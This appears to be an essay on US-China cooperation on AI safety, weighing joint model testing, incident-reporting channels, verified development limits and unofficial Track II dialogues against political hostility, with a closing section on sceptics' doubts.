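Cooperating on testing is riskier because a good test draws out everything a model can do, and the techniques for doing that can also improve models. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers have since built that instruction into some systems. Tests for dangerous biological or hacking skills also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. A partner could sabotage shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, or put it to harmful uses.

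Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the two countries could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data. Sheehan thinks that a technique which made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. A president who had promised victory over China would care much more about the 2 per cent gain in capability. Neither country could easily see whether the other had used a shared method to build a stronger model, because the work would happen inside a laboratory.

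Bucknall and colleagues considered technical risks and mostly left out politics. If Washington were trying to remove the Party, drafting a protocol with Americans could end a Chinese official's career even if the protocol gave away no secrets. The table therefore lists even general exchanges as very unlikely if the US declares regime change as its aim.

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. But the documents date from 2024 or earlier, and Trump has since revoked a Biden executive order that the comparison relied on.

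Similar wording can also hide different aims. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chance of meaningful progress in official talks. The seven former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other six, who came from the AI safety field and unofficial talks, were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel found most of the 13 through personal contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide, but the more pessimistic group had taken part in official talks with China.

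When Kimmel ranked subjects by both value and feasibility, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls and non-state actors joined nuclear risk at the top. Bucknall and colleagues say tests in these fields are among the most likely to expose secrets. The most valuable subjects are therefore poor candidates for joint testing, but governments could compare the threats they have seen without explaining how they test for them.

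### Rules each country would want anyway

A government that regulates its own AI developers reveals little to its rival, because it publishes the rules but keeps the test results private. Its companies may lose ground if the rival regulates less strictly, and although the government can read the rival's laws, it can't easily see whether they are enforced. Even so, its own rules still protect it from its companies' accidents, which is their main benefit.

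Both governments have adopted such rules for their own reasons. China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That year, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, though they may refuse.

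MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons before the 2024 joint statement, and that the two negotiated only when and how to say so. If this is right, a hostile declaration might end the joint statement without changing either country's practice.

Hostility could even strengthen some rules. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both governments moving towards tighter control over who may use their strongest models, partly because each fears that the other will turn those models against it. An openly hostile policy would increase that fear.

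Rules that slow AI development are less likely to survive open hostility. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety, or even go to war, if they saw American leadership in AI as a threat to the Party's survival. A declared US aim of victory would put some of the same pressure on Beijing. It would also put pressure on the US government, because a president who had promised to win would struggle to defend a law that delayed American companies.

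### Why verified limits would go first

Verified limits have some support in Washington. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of development. The table still lists such limits as unlikely under current policy, because each country would have to reveal a great deal and could fall behind if the other cheated.

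*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments start by telling each other where their largest AI data centres are and what their newest systems can do. This would help each judge how close the other was to dangerous AI. But some analysts already fear attacks on data centres, and a Chinese general who expected the United States to seek to overthrow the Party might see the data centre locations as a list of targets.

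Cheating would be hard to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks into six layers, possibly including sensors on AI chips, and lists unsolved technical problems. The layers are meant to catch violations that get past any one of them, but inspectors may also learn how a data centre protects itself.

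Cheating becomes harder to deter over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which neither country may advance beyond an agreed point. The pause can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later would reach that point faster and leave its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Verified safety research in both countries extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

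These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is a serious problem for any long pause. Two governments that began a pause on good terms would need better monitoring over time. If a new US president then declared an aim of regime change, Beijing would have to admit more inspectors just as it became more afraid of them.

McGuire observes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis was followed by a hotline and a partial test ban, but neither needed inspectors. A shared AI disaster might therefore lead to a better warning system or a ban on some visible activity long before China let American inspectors into its laboratories.

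### Design choices that might help

Good design could make the modest agreements more likely to last. Elmgren and Koh propose that civilian agencies run the incident channel, because Beijing has often cut military links to show displeasure. They suggest the US State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

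Technical staff would keep the calls useful, but neither country has an agency with both the necessary knowledge and power. Asia Society describes CAISI as the US government's largest source of expertise in testing advanced models, but CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing one. China's foreign ministry cannot direct the country's security and industrial agencies. Technical offices are also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Chinese regulator is both a state body and a Party organ, and it polices online speech. Elmgren and Koh recommend dealing with its state side, but a Congress committed to ending Party rule would probably not accept that distinction.

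A narrow scope would keep old disputes out of the channel. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and have clearly hostile acts by a government handled elsewhere. Officials would still need to be free to call before they knew who was responsible, because an accident and an attack may look identical in the first hour.

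The governments could also promise to keep the channel open whatever else they suspended. No court could enforce this promise, so regular use might protect the channel better than the promise alone. If technicians exchanged routine messages every week, stopping would take a deliberate decision, and the other side would quickly notice. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They use the maritime safety agreement between the two armed forces as a model, and conclude that talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both countries. But that agreement has a mixed record, and China cancelled its meetings in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

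The American experts Sheehan, Singer and McGuire disagree about much else, but all three reject trading chips for safety and want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks. Sheehan adds that governments will not solve hard technical problems as a half-hearted concession to someone else, and that Washington should walk away if concessions are all Beijing wants. Yet the two governments placed the AI dialogue inside their trade negotiations, where a quarrel over tariffs could stop it. But moving it out would remove one of Beijing's reasons to attend. One compromise would leave the dialogue with the trade negotiators and put the incident channel under other agencies, so that warnings could continue if the trade talks failed.

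### What could continue without official talks

Unofficial meetings between scholars and former officials, known as Track II talks, can continue when governments stop speaking. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It helped prepare the official 2024 meeting in Geneva and continued after the government dialogue lapsed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that American researchers who visited China shortly before the May 2026 summit to discuss loss of control over AI found enough common ground for structured talks.

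Track II talks would be useful if the US declared that its aim was victory, but they could endanger Chinese participants if it declared that its aim was regime change. The talks depend on visas and official tolerance, and the Party already suspects academic exchanges of spreading subversion. They could preserve personal contacts and technical knowledge until relations improve, but they could not replace the incident channel, because scholars have no authority to confirm that a cyberattack was an accident.

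Multilateral bodies let Chinese and American officials meet without either government inviting the other. In July 2026 the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the first report of a new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Scientific reports suit such bodies because they rely largely on public knowledge. Binding rules are much less likely. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, while Xi called for closer coordination.

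Either country could also help the other without negotiating. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese hospitals and banks that use the same software would benefit, and the United States would have a reason to do the work even if Beijing gave nothing in return.

### The case that dialogue achieves little

Sceptics doubt that even a lasting dialogue would change China's behaviour. McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI, close enough to hope to catch up, and expects it to break any limits it did accept. He writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He sees the 2024 nuclear statement as a special case because he can think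 of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

An earlier agreement supports the sceptics. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on proving intent and neither country trusted the other to judge that. Kimmel also reports that hawks complain that long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay changes in American policy. Washington's long pause in blacklisting Chinese companies partly supports this complaint, although the trade truce probably mattered more to that decision than AI did.

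Sheehan replies that modest cooperation does not require Beijing to change its mind about the rivalry. Each government would reduce dangers in its own interest, and talks would help both do it better. Without any information about the other, each will assume it has abandoned safety to win the race. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the two countries to exchange technical practices without either having to make a concession, and even McGuire supports a narrow dialogue.

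The reply is convincing for incident warnings, which can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between governments that do not want to reconcile. It is less convincing for the AI race itself. Sheehan accepts that parallel safety efforts may not be enough, and a hotline would not stop two frightened governments from building AI faster than they could make it safe.
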